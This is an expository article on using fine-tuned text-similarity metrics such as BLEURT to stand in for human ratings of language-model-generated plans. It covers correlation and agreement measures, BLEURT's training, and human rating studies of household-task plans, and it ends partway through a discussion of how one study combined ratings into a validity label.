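# Fine-tuned text-similarity metrics as substitutes for human ratings of generated plans

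## Generated plans, human labels and similarity metrics

A generated plan is a list of steps that a language model writes, in ordinary language, for reaching a stated goal. The goal can be as small as seeing a film or as large as a medical study. Such requests are common. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which how-to advice made up about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations. The model that writes the plan is called the planner, and its developers need to know how often its plans would work.

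The direct way to evaluate a generated plan is to ask people to rate it, but this is slow and costs money, so developers have looked for automatic substitutes. One is the similarity metric, a function that scores how close a generated plan is to a reference plan, usually one that a person wrote. Some similarity metrics count shared words using a fixed formula. Others, called learned metrics, are neural networks trained to predict the rating a person would give. BLEURT, which Google published in 2020, is a learned metric that users can train further on their own labels, including people's judgements of plans.

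### Why a program can rarely check a plan

In classical planning research, plans can be checked mechanically. Cao, Men and colleagues (2025) give the standard definition in *Large Language Models for Planning*. A planning problem has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, an initial state and a set of goal states. A plan is a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁. It solves the problem if applying sᵢ₊₁ = T(sᵢ, aᵢ) step by step from the initial state leads to a goal state. The verifier in *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark for planning under constraints, checks this by simulating the actions one at a time. It returns "invalid" if an action is impossible in the current state, and otherwise tests whether the final state satisfies the goal.

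But somebody has to write down S, A and T, which Cao and colleagues describe as laborious and dependent on experts. They also note that small modelling errors can make the whole plan fail. The work is feasible for a narrow domain. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TravelPlanner*, could check travel itineraries with scripts because every flight, restaurant and hotel came from a closed database of nearly four million records. *GNNVerifier* (2026) points out that mathematics can be checked by final answers and programming by unit tests. Nobody has a transition function that covers everyday tasks in general, such as cooking, filing taxes and gardening.

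Even a good simulator may not show whether a plan accomplishes its task. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, used VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 basic actions. They could use the software to check whether an agent was able to carry out a plan, but they needed human raters to judge whether the plan amounted to "breakfast", since the task is vague and people have breakfast in many ways. The obvious way to test a research plan is to run the research, but Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, consider this infeasible for most open-ended questions.

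Raters are expensive, though. Chang and colleagues spent $3,600, or $18 a plan, on having three people label 200 how-to plans that required no specialist knowledge. They put the cost of having OpenAI's GPT-5 judge 7,000 plans at about $15. Rating also takes time. The expert study by Goel and colleagues took 225 hours, and each new version of a planner needs new ratings. In *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT*, Sellam and Parikh (2020) estimate that a human survey of a few thousand texts can take days and dozens of people. Raters cannot do some jobs at all, such as scoring every plan a planner tries during training when the score serves as the reward.

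Similarity metrics also require human work, because someone must write the reference plans. Xie and colleagues' annotators took an average of 12 minutes per travel plan. But each reference plan can be reused to evaluate every later planner.

### Four ways to make a cup of tea

Suppose the goal is "make a cup of tea". The table gives a reference plan and four generated plans to be scored, called candidate plans.

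| Plan | Steps |
|---|---|
| Reference | Fill the kettle with water. Boil the water in the kettle. Put a tea bag in a cup. Pour the water into the cup. Wait three minutes. Take out the tea bag. |
| A | Run some water into a kettle. Heat it until it bubbles. Drop a teabag into your mug. Add the hot water. Leave it to steep briefly. Remove the teabag. |
| B | Fill a mug with water. Microwave it for two minutes. Spoon in loose tea leaves. Let them brew. Strain the tea into a second mug. |
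| C | Fill the kettle with water. Put a tea bag in a cup. Pour the water into the cup. Boil the water in the kettle. Wait three minutes. Take out the tea bag. |
| D | Boil the water in the kettle. Put a tea bag in a cup. Pour the water into the cup. Wait three minutes. Take out the tea bag. |

Candidate A is a paraphrase of the reference. B is a valid plan that uses another method. C has the same six steps as the reference, but pours the water into the cup before boiling the kettle. D leaves out filling the kettle, which most people would do without being told but a household robot might not.

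### Correctness labels and commonsense labels

A correctness label is a rater's judgement of whether the steps would achieve the goal, but studies word the question differently. Huang and colleagues asked ten people to answer yes or no to whether the task could be completed "in any reasonable scenario using the provided steps". Chang and colleagues had raters look for a critical failure, meaning an omission, contradiction, extra action or vagueness bad enough to block the goal. In one of their examples, a plan for selling a share in a jointly owned apartment omits the 30 days in which the co-owners may buy that share first. *PlaSma* (Brahman, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2023) used five-point scales for the order of the steps, their coverage of what is necessary, and overall quality. Candidate D might well pass under Huang and colleagues' wording but lose points for coverage under *PlaSma*'s.

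A commonsense label is a rater's judgement of whether the steps respect ordinary facts about the world. For example, Huang and colleagues note that a fridge has to be open before anyone can take the milk out. Xie and colleagues use "commonsense" more broadly. Their constraints include taking a sensible route between cities and never visiting the same restaurant twice on a trip, though the second is a matter of taste. *Smart Language Agents in Real-World Planning* (2024), which reuses their test, describes such constraints as ones a traveller doesn't have to follow but naturally will. In both travel studies, a program applied the constraints inside a closed world, but a person has to apply them to free text about the open world.

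The two labels often agree, as they do for A, B and C, but they can differ. Huang and colleagues print a human-written plan for "Breakfast" in which the agent picks up food in the dining room, carries it to the bedroom, switches on the television, lies down and eats. This meets the goal, though oddly. Another human-written plan, for "Feed me", puts food on a plate, finds a fork and ends with "Eat plate". Conversely, one of their model's plans for "Brush teeth" is to find the toothbrush, turn to it, point at it and wash it. Each step is possible, but the teeth don't get brushed. The labels also differ for D, because a person who followed it would probably get tea, but as written it boils an empty kettle.

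Huang and colleagues found that raters called 78% of the plans from the largest GPT-3 model correct, but only 8% passed the simulator's executability check. The low pass rate exaggerates how often the plans failed on common sense, because a plan also failed the check if its wording did not match the simulator's fixed vocabulary.

### Kinds of automatic score

Word-overlap metrics count the words or word sequences that a candidate shares with one or more references. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures precision, the share of the candidate's word sequences that also occur in the reference. It averages this over sequences of several lengths and applies a penalty to candidates that are too short. ROUGE mainly measures recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the candidate. Its variant ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same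 order. Neither metric takes the goal as input.

On the tea plans, the two good plans, A and B, overlap far less with the reference than the broken plan and the incomplete one do. Leaving punctuation aside, 8 of the 29 words in A occur in the reference, and only 1 of its 28 two-word sequences. The counts are 11 of 25 and 2 of 24 for B, and 32 of 32 and 28 of 31 for C. For D, everything matches. *Plansformer* (2022), which reported BLEU and ROUGE for machine-generated plans, acknowledged that neither has a direct meaning for planning. Real plans also differ this much. Huang and colleagues measured the longest common subsequence between programs that different people had written for the same household task, as a fraction of the longer program, and the highest value they found was 0.489.

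Embedding metrics compare the meanings of the same two texts instead of their spellings. BERTScore uses BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its use in context. It then pairs each word with its closest counterpart in the other text and averages the similarities. "Mug" and "cup" count as near matches, which should help A. It is less clear that B gains much, or that C loses much, since every word in C has an exact match in the reference and only the context differs.

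A learned metric such as BLEURT also takes a candidate and a reference, but its developers start from BERT and adjust the network's parameters until its output predicts human ratings. In principle, such a metric can learn that the order of boiling and pouring matters, provided the training labels are lower for texts that get it wrong. The choice between these metrics can change which model scores higher. In *RESPONSE* (2025), a benchmark of advice for people in a crisis, BLEURT scored GPT-4's answers about immediate action slightly above Claude 3's, while BLEU and BERTScore scored Claude 3's higher.

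A plan critic judges a plan without comparing it to a reference. Brahman and colleagues collected 13,000 human judgements of "valid" or "invalid" and trained RoBERTa-Large, a relative of BERT, to reproduce them. For ordinary plans, the critic takes the goal and the plan as input and outputs a confidence that the plan is valid. Raters were told to call a plan invalid if its steps were in an illogical order, off topic or incomplete, which covers C and arguably D. The team used critics of this type to cut a pool of 140,000 generated plans to about 58,000. B is at no disadvantage here for using a microwave, but all of the critic's knowledge of tea has to come from its training.

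A prompted judge is a general language model that is instructed in words and has not been trained on the labels. Its prompt contains at least the goal and the plan, and often a reference or a list of criteria. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), such judges criticised household plans step by step without a simulator. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, give the judge a reference solution but tell it that departing from the reference is not an error if the alternative works, so B would not be penalised. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) raises the usual worry that a judge unable to solve the task may be unable to recognise a solution.

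Some systems fit more than one of these categories. Chang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on about 73,000 judgements from a prompted GPT-5 rather than on human labels. The model takes the goal, a list of resources, the reference and the candidate as input.

### Measuring agreement with raters

We judge any kind of score by whether it agrees with human ratings. In the next table, the ratings and the learned metric's scores are invented to show the arithmetic. The overlap column is the share of two-word sequences from the counts above.

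| Candidate | Mean human rating (1–5) | Two-word overlap | Learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| B | 4 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| C | 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| D | 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Pearson's correlation r measures how nearly the points lie on a straight line. With x for the metric's scores, y for the ratings, and x̄ and ȳ for their means,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²].

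The correlation coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Here the learned metric's correlation with human ratings is 0.77 and the overlap score's is −0.81. Plans with higher overlap scores therefore tended to get lower human ratings, so a developer using that score would do better to reverse it.

Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's formula applied to ranks, and is 0.80 for the learned metric and −0.80 for overlap. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of plans that the metric orders correctly minus the number it orders incorrectly, divided by the total number of pairs. The learned metric orders five of the six pairs correctly and reverses B and D, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

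When the label is yes or no, the simplest measure is accuracy, the share of plans on which the metric's result matches the rater's label. Suppose the raters label A, B and D correct and C incorrect, and the developer counts a learned score above 0.5 as a yes. The metric then passes A and D and fails B and C. Only B is a mismatch, so accuracy is 75%.

Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts it:

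κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement to expect if each side gave out its yeses and noes at random in the same proportions as before. The raters label three quarters of the plans yes and the metric passes half, so pₑ = 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5, and κ = (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. A "metric" that answers yes to everything also has an accuracy of 75% on these four plans, but its κ is 0.

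In *Idea2Plan* (2025), two annotators answered yes-or-no questions about generated research plans and agreed 88.4% of the time, with a κ of 0.768. By the same formula, these figures imply a chance agreement of 50%, as expected when yes and no are about equally common. If one answer had been much more common, chance agreement would have been higher, and the same 88.4% would have given a lower κ.

### Single plans and whole planners

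A metric can rank planners accurately but rank individual plans poorly. To measure system-level agreement, which concerns planners, one averages each planner's scores over all goals and compares these averages with the raters' averages. Item-level agreement concerns individual plans, and *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to compute it. One can pool all the outputs and compute a single correlation ("global" level), correlate across planners for each goal and average the results ("input" level), or correlate across goals for each planner and average those. The paper reserves the name "item level" for the third method. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), a study of filling gaps in stories, calls the input-level method "sample-level".

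A small case shows how far these can diverge. Planners P and Q each write a plan for the same two goals. Raters give P's plans 5 and 3, and Q's 3 and 1. The metric gives P's plans 0.6 and 0.8, and Q's 0.3 and 0.5. On average P wins with both, 4 to 2 and 0.7 to 0.4, so the system-level correlation is 1. Within each goal P also wins with both, so the input-level correlation is 1. But for each planner taken alone the metric prefers the worse plan, and the correlation across goals is −1. Pool all four plans and Pearson's r is about 0.20. (With only two points a correlation is always 1 or −1 unless there is a tie, one reason to be wary of system-level results from a handful of planners.)

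Gao and colleagues found that the choice of correlation method matters with real data. They scored the outputs in six datasets with 32 metrics and compared twelve ways of computing the correlation (four groupings times three coefficients). On a set of news summaries, every change of method changed the ranking of the metrics, and changing the grouping had the largest effect. System-level correlations were the worst at telling two metrics apart, which is unsurprising because they reduce 1,600 summaries to 16 averages. The datasets covered summaries, translations, stories, dialogue and text written from data, but not plans. However, the correlations are calculated the same way for any kind of text.

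Whether system-level or item-level agreement matters depends on how the metric will be used. Choosing between two planners can tolerate errors on single plans, as long as they cancel out and do not favour one planner. Filtering out bad plans before a user reads them, or rewarding a planner for each good one, requires item-level agreement, and high system-level agreement is not evidence of that.

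## How BLEURT works and how it is fine-tuned on labelled plans

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) developed BLEURT on translations and descriptions of data, using human ratings of sentence pairs, so it needs further training for use on plans.

### From two texts to one score

BERT works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BLEURT joins the tokens of the reference x and the candidate x̃ into one sequence, with a classification token (CLS) in front. BERT then computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. Each layer updates each vector using all the others, so the vector for "boil" in the candidate can reflect where "pour" appears in both texts. BERTScore runs BERT on each text separately, so the vectors for one text can't reflect the other.

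The CLS vector serves as a summary of the pair. A linear layer turns it into the score:

ŷ = W·v_CLS + b.

The larger of the two original versions has 24 layers and a v_CLS with 1,024 entries. W therefore holds 1,024 weights, and b is a single number. The formula does not limit the score to the range 0 to 1. In an example in Hugging Face's *Metric Card for BLEURT*, "hello there" scores 1.03 when compared with itself.

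Training minimises the mean squared error over N rated pairs, where yᵢ is the human rating:

ℓ = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)².

If the rating is 1 and the network outputs 0.6, the pair adds 0.16 to the sum. Training changes all of BERT's parameters as well as W and b.

The meaning of the score therefore depends on what the raters judged. According to Google Research, most of them rated how much they agreed that a translation "adequately expresses the meaning of the reference", and their ratings also tended to follow its fluency. So before any fine-tuning on plans, BLEURT estimates how well a candidate restates the reference plan, not whether its steps would achieve the goal.

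### Training on synthetic sentence pairs

Sellam and Parikh regarded training on ratings alone as brittle, because the largest public collection held about 260,000 ratings and covered only news. The team therefore added a stage between BERT's original training and the fine-tuning on ratings. They took 1.8 million segments of Wikipedia text and made about 6.5 million altered versions in three ways:

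- Mask-filling: a program blanks out up to 15 tokens, either scattered or consecutive, and BERT fills the gaps. The result is fluent but may differ in content.
- Back-translation: translation models turn the text into another language and back into English. This usually gives a paraphrase, sometimes with the kind of error that real translation systems make.
- Word dropping: a program deletes a random number of words, up to the whole text. The team did this to about 30% of the altered versions.

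Nobody rated these pairs. The model learned to predict the outputs of existing programs instead.

| Signal | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|
| BLEU | Overlap in word sequences |
| ROUGE | Precision, recall and their combination, the F-score |
| BERTScore | The same three quantities, computed from embeddings |
| Back-translation likelihood | How probable each text is as a round-trip translation of the other, via French and via German |
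| Entailment | The probabilities that the original implies the altered version, contradicts it, or does neither |
| Back-translation flag | Whether back-translation or mask-filling produced the altered version |

The likelihood signal needs some explanation. Let z be the original and z̃ the altered version. The exact probability of getting from z to z̃ through French is a sum over every possible French sentence, which no computer can evaluate. Sellam and colleagues kept only the most likely French translation, z*, and used

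τ = log P(z̃ | z*) / |z̃|,

where P comes from a French-to-English translation model and |z̃| is the number of tokens. Dividing by length stops long texts from scoring low merely because they are long.

Every signal k has its own linear layer on the same CLS vector and its own loss ℓₖ. This is squared error for the numerical signals and cross-entropy, a standard loss for classification, for entailment and the flag. With M synthetic pairs, the total is

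ℓ_pre = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ γₖ ℓₖ.

The team chose the weights γₖ by testing combinations on translation ratings from 2017. They ran this stage for 800,000 steps of 32 pairs each, but most of the benefit came in the first 400,000 steps, or about two passes through the data.

Sellam and colleagues tested the signals with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They trained some versions on one signal and others on all but one, then compared Kendall's τ on the 2017 translation ratings. BERTScore, entailment and the back-translation likelihoods improved agreement with raters, while BLEU and ROUGE reduced it. The team left open whether to drop those two, since overlap might agree better with raters on some future task. Plans seem unlikely to be such a task, given how badly overlap did on the tea example, but an ablation on translations doesn't measure the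 size of the effect on plans.

### Checkpoints and defaults

Since October 2021, Google Research has recommended the BLEURT-20 checkpoint, a saved model that users can run or train further. *Learning Compact Metrics for MT* (Pu, Chung and colleagues, 2021) describes its design, which keeps the linear layer but replaces BERT with RemBERT, a 32-layer model that covers 104 languages.

BLEURT-20 does not use the six signals. *BLEURT Checkpoints*, in the project's documentation, lists its training data as about 430,000 rated translations and about 160,000 much cruder synthetic pairs. In the "perfect" pairs the candidate is a copy of the reference, and in the "catastrophic" pairs it is a string of random tokens. In *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English*, Sellam, Pu and colleagues (2020) explain that early experiments with a multilingual version of the signal stage were inconclusive,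 so they fine-tuned a multilingual BERT directly on human ratings. The harm from BLEU and ROUGE is therefore mainly a concern for the older, English-only checkpoints, which did go through the signal stage.

Google also offers three smaller versions of BLEURT-20, which are faster but less accurate. It made them by distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce a large one's scores.

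| Checkpoint | Layers | Parameters | Minutes per 1,000 pairs, no GPU | Minutes per 1,000 pairs, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-20 | 32 | 579 million | 80.4 | 3.8 |
| BLEURT-20-D12 | 12 | 167 million | 24.4 | 1.2 |
| BLEURT-20-D6 | 6 | 45 million | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| BLEURT-20-D3 | 3 | 30 million | 2.7 | 0.2 |

These times are without optimisation, and grouping texts of similar length should make scoring two to ten times faster. Even the largest model is fast enough for evaluating a planner once a week.

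Users who name no checkpoint do not get the recommended one. Google's program loads a tiny test model that Google Research advises against using because it is very inaccurate. The metric card from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and evaluation software, also lists a tiny model as the default, but the code of its *BLEURT metric* (2020) loads bleurt-base-128, an older 12-layer model. The mbrs library loads BLEURT-20-D12. Scores from different checkpoints are not comparable, so a study that reports "BLEURT" should name the checkpoint, and a pass mark chosen for one checkpoint is not valid for another.

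### A recipe for plans

Most steps of the recipe have been used on other kinds of text. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned BLEURT on translation and on the WebNLG challenge, in which systems turn database facts into sentences. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) trained BERT on human judgements of whether an answer could stand in for a reference answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) trained a newer model of the same type on about a million answers to exam, reading and mathematics questions. A language model labelled these answers, and it agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time on a sample. None of these experiments used plans, so applying the steps to plans is itself an inference. The last column lists any inferences beyond this one.

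| Step | Published practice on other text | Further inference for plans |
|---|---|---|
| Collect candidates from several planners | Sellam and colleagues used nine systems, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues 36 | How many planners are enough |
| Pair each candidate with one or more references | WebNLG has one to three references per input | Giving every pair the label of the whole plan |
| Turn yes and no into 1 and 0 | Bulian and colleagues took the majority vote of raters | Using the share of yes votes, such as 0.7 |
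| Train one model per label | Sellam and colleagues treated meaning, grammar and fluency as separate tasks | Training one model with two outputs |
| Split the data so that nothing leaks | Sellam and colleagues split by system or by input | Holding out goals and planners together |
| Take the highest score over the references | Sellam and colleagues did this on WebNLG | Assuming that one match is enough for a plan |
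| Choose a threshold | Bulian and colleagues tuned theirs on training data | Tuning it on held-out plans |

Useful candidates are harder to collect from a planner that was trained on the reference plans, because it may simply reproduce them. Bulian and colleagues had the same problem with question answering. They split the questions into five parts and answered each part with a model trained on the other four, which gave them realistic mistakes to label.

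The pairing step changes what the metric measures. Bulian and colleagues had people judge each candidate against a particular reference, whereas a correctness label applies to the plan alone. Candidate B therefore gets a target of 1 even when it is paired with the kettle plan, which it hardly resembles. Training on such pairs moves the model from measuring only similarity towards predicting whether a plan is correct, with the reference as a worked example.

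One network could also predict both labels, with two linear layers on the CLS vector and a loss that adds the two errors. BLEURT's synthetic stage already predicts its signals this way. However, the public program outputs only one score per pair, so a developer would have to change the code. The two labels also agree on many plans, so a shared network would have few examples to learn the difference from. Separate models seem easier to start with.

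Splitting data carelessly into training and test sets can make a metric look much better than it is. If plans for "make a cup of tea" are in both sets, the model can do well by memorising what a good tea plan looks like. Pu and colleagues made sure that no reference translation appeared on both sides of their split, and *RoBLEURT Submission for the WMT2021 Metrics Task* (2022) grouped items with the same source and reference before dividing them. For plans, near-duplicate tasks such as "brew some tea" should go in the same group too. Holding out planners matters because a model might otherwise learn to recognise a planner's style and predict that planner's average rating.

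Holding out both goals and planners leaves many labelled plans unused. Suppose people have labelled plans from six planners for 300 goals, 1,800 in all. The developer trains on 200 goals and four planners (800 plans), tunes on 50 more goals and the fifth planner (50 plans), and tests on the last 50 goals and the sixth planner (50 plans). The other 900 plans fit none of the three sets. With only 50 test plans, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The developer can still use the 200 leftover plans that the four training planners wrote for the test goals to check whether a drop in accuracy is due to the new goals or the new planner.

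Training settings need adjusting for sets this small. Google's fine-tuning program trains on one file of rated pairs and saves the version that does best on a separate validation file. Sellam and colleagues trained for 40,000 steps of 32 pairs and checked the validation score every 1,500 steps. With 800 pairs, one pass takes 25 steps, so the first check would come after 60 passes, when the model may have already memorised the labels. Checking every pass or two makes more sense. The best choice of learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, depends on the checkpoint. Sellam and colleagues used 0.00001, but Pu and colleagues tried eight values for the 32-layer model and got the best results with 0.000001.

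Taking the highest score over several references suits plans, since a good plan needs to follow only one workable method. Averaging, which Sellam, Pu and colleagues used when they combined several metrics and references for German translations, would lower B's score for every reference that uses a kettle. But taking the highest score gives a bad plan more chances to pass. If a bad plan has a 10% chance of passing against each reference, and the errors are independent, its chance of passing with three references is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Developers should therefore use these highest scores to choose the threshold, with the same number of references they will have later.

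A threshold of 0.5 is reasonable only after training on yes/no labels. Bulian and colleagues found that tuning the threshold raised their trained model's accuracy only from 89.7% to 89.8%, but raised a word-overlap score's accuracy from 76.0% to 82.9%. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.5 to BLEURT without fine-tuning it, accuracy was 15.1% on an easy science exam and 85.3% on a hard mathematics competition. A metric that marked nearly every answer wrong would produce this pattern, because models get most of the easy questions right and most of the hard ones wrong. Both figures are therefore weak evidence of how well BLEURT ranks answers.

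### Length, format, goal and loss

BLEURT's checkpoints limit the combined length of the two texts. The older ones come in versions for 128 and 512 tokens, and BLEURT-20 takes 512. Three tokens are markers, which leaves about 62 per plan in the short version and 254 in the long one. The tea reference, with 32 words and six full stops, has roughly 38 tokens and fits either. A plan of ten 12-word steps has about 130 tokens and does not fit the short version, which Hugging Face's code loads by default. BLEURT cuts off any text over the limit, and if this removes the last steps, the model cannot learn to find mistakes in them, whatever the labels. Developers should count how many of their plans are too long before training. Even within the limit, a long list of steps is unlike the translated news on which BLEURT-20 was trained.

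Google's command-line program expects one text per line and would count a plan with line breaks as several texts. The steps therefore have to go into a single string, in the same format for references and candidates. Step numbers might make the order easier for the model to use and would add about two tokens a step, though this is a guess. Bullets and headings that only one planner uses are best removed, because they identify the planner. Format can matter a good deal. Using questions whose answers come from a given passage, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained one model on fixed-format answers and another on free-form answers. On free-form test answers, the model trained on the fixed format reached 84.3% accuracy, and the model trained on free-form answers reached 91.6%.

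BLEURT has no input for the goal. For translation, Sellam, Pu and colleagues also left out the source sentence, although they noted that other researchers had included it with great success. Results from question answering suggest that including the goal could help. Bulian and colleagues' model reached 89.3% accuracy from the two answers alone and 90.7% with the question added, but only 89.5% when they also added the passage containing the answer. They suspected that accuracy fell because the passage was long and mostly irrelevant, and because too few training examples depended on it. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues removed the question, accuracy fell from 89.2% to 84.2% on reading questions but was unaffected on mathematics.

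Plans probably resemble the reading questions more, because a goal can contain a condition that the reference meets without mentioning it. If the goal is "make tea without a kettle", candidate A fails and B succeeds. The simplest way to include the goal is to put it at the front of the reference string. This makes sense only with fine-tuning, since without it BLEURT would treat the goal as content missing from the candidate.

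The last choice is the loss. Squared error works with yes/no labels: if 70% of similar plans are labelled correct, the prediction that minimises it is 0.7. The usual alternative, which Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used, is binary cross-entropy. It first squeezes the linear layer's output s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and then computes

ℓ = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

Cross-entropy is also lowest at 0.7 in the example, and p always stays between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes more heavily than squared error does. For a plan labelled incorrect, raising the prediction from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the squared error from 0.81 to 0.98, but cross-entropy from 2.3 to 4.6. This also makes cross-entropy more sensitive to wrong labels. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found their model's probabilities fairly accurate without adjustment, and nearly perfect after dividing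 s by 1.75. For graded ratings, such as a five-point scale, squared error is the natural choice.

### Candidates B and C in training

Raters label candidate B, the microwave plan, correct and C, which pours the water before boiling it, incorrect, but the synthetic signals would score C higher. C's wording is almost the same as the reference's, so its BLEU, ROUGE and probably BERTScore are high. Its entailment score could be lower, but few synthetic pairs reorder steps this way, because mask-filling leaves the surrounding words in place, word dropping only deletes, and back-translation is unlikely to move a whole step past another. None of these techniques produces a different method that also works, like B. BLEURT-20's synthetic pairs are no better, since C is far closer to a perfect copy than to random tokens.

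Suppose a checkpoint initially scores B at 0.4 and C at 0.9 (both figures are invented). With targets of 1 and 0, the squared errors are 0.36 and 0.81. Training raises B's score and lowers C's. The initial push on C is one and a half times as strong because it is proportional to the error before squaring, which is 0.9 for C and 0.6 for B. A second reference that uses a microwave could also raise B's score, without any labels, since B's highest score would then come from that reference. C's score would stay high because C still matches the kettle plan.

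The model could fit these labels by wrongly learning that less overlap with the reference makes a plan better, since that rule gives the right answer for A, B, C and D. To rule this out, the training set needs plans that break the pattern. One is a harmless reordering that puts the tea bag in the cup first, then fills the kettle, boils the water and continues as in the reference. This plan works, even though 29 of its 31 two-word sequences match the reference, only one more than for C. Another is a plan in unfamiliar words that fails, such as microwaving dry tea leaves and adding cold milk. With all of these plans labelled, overlap no longer predicts the answer, and the model has to use the order of boiling and pouring.

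Some evidence from question answering suggests that targeted examples help. *CFMatch* (2024) reports that a BERT classifier accepted "pear" for "apple" and "queen" for "king" because the words are close in meaning, and that a version trained with additional examples rejected both. A developer could produce similar examples for plans by swapping steps automatically, but a person would still have to label them, since a program that could identify the harmless swaps could check the plans itself.

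## Rating studies: what human labels of plans measure

A metric fine-tuned on human labels also learns any mistakes the raters shared. These labels depend on how much of each plan the raters saw, what the researchers asked them, and how the researchers combined the answers.

### Ten raters and 88 household tasks

Huang and colleagues drew 88 tasks at random from VirtualHome's 292. Raters saw the plans in shuffled order and did not know which planner had written each one. In the questionnaire, they were told that there was no correct answer and that they should use their "first intuition". They were also warned that restating a task does not complete it, and asked to settle on a standard and keep to it.

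The raters' standards differed a good deal. On average, the ten raters passed 78% of the largest GPT-3 model's plans, with a standard error of 6.4 points. Multiplying by √10 gives a standard deviation of about 20 points across raters, so one rater could easily have passed 60% of the plans and another 95%.

Few of these plans could run in the simulator, so the team used a second language model to replace each step with the most similar of the 47,522 steps that VirtualHome allows. They did the same with plans from Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code.

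| Plans | Executable in VirtualHome | Rated correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, free text | 7.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3, translated | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Codex, free text | 18.1% | 64.9% |
| Codex, translated | 78.6% | 54.9% |
| Written by people in VirtualHome's vocabulary | 100% | 70.1% |

Translation made far more plans executable but lowered rated correctness by 10 to 12 points. Huang and colleagues found that the translating model handled compound steps such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" badly, and that some plans stopped too early, partly because VirtualHome lacked an action they needed.

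The people who wrote the human plans had to use the same limited vocabulary, and raters rejected 30% of their plans. A developer would use these human plans as references for a similarity metric. The one for "Change sheets and pillow cases" is to find a pillow, turn to it, look at it and grab it. A candidate that matches this reference perfectly should still get a correctness label of 0. Developers should therefore have people rate the reference plans too.

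Raters also passed some plans that they should have failed. For "Go to sleep", GPT-2, an older and smaller model, produced the single step "Go to bed". Huang and colleagues report that such plans sometimes misled raters, who may have overlooked the common-sense actions that the model left out. These labels overstate the quality of plans meant for a robot.

### Plans cut off at the first failure

In *CAPE*, Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2022) tested a method that asks a language model for a corrective action whenever a step fails. They generated plans for 100 household tasks and sent the plans for half of the tasks to raters on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Five people labelled each plan correct or incorrect. They saw the plan only up to the last step the agent could execute.

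Cutting a plan at its first failed step makes the label depend on the simulator's rules as well as the plan's quality. If step three of an eight-step plan fails, raters see only the first two steps and will probably reject the plan, however sensible the other steps were. In a simulator that tracks whether the kettle is full, candidate D from the tea example would fail at its first step, and raters would see no plan. A developer who fine-tunes a metric on such labels should give it the shortened text that the raters saw.

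Raman and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. Here pₒ is the share of rater pairs that agree about a plan, averaged over plans, and pₑ is the sum of the squared shares of yes and no answers. For plans made with Huang and colleagues' method, 38% of the answers were yes and κ was 0.47. This gives

pₑ = 0.38² + 0.62² ≈ 0.53 and pₒ = 0.53 + 0.47 × (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.75.

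Two raters picked at random would thus disagree on one plan in four. Across the ten planning methods, κ ranged from 0.33 to 0.51 in VirtualHome. In a real-robot demonstration with only six tasks in two rooms, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.71. The method with the highest rated correctness in that demonstration, 50%, had a κ of 0.12, so pairs of raters agreed only 56% of the time.

Rated correctness for Huang and colleagues' method also varied between studies, from 66% in their own to 38% in Raman and colleagues' and 18% in a test by Brahman and colleagues. But the plans differed, because Brahman and colleagues had trouble reproducing GPT-3's outputs, and Raman and colleagues used other tasks and cut the plans short. Brahman and colleagues' raters gave human-written plans 67%, close to the 70% in Huang and colleagues' study, so much of the gap between those two studies probably comes from the generated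 plans rather than stricter raters. Whatever the cause, the share of plans rated correct in one study is a poor guide to the base rate in another.

### From four ratings to one label

Brahman and colleagues selected 263 workers through a paid qualification round to label the 13,000 plans used to train their critic. Three workers rated each plan for topicality, ordering, completeness and achievability (whether anyone could reach the goal).

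Each question had five possible answers. "Definitely", "mostly" and "somewhat" counted as 1, and "hardly" and "not at all" as 0. The team averaged the three workers' answers and called a plan valid if it scored above 0.25 on achievability, topicality and ordering, and at least 0.65 on completeness.

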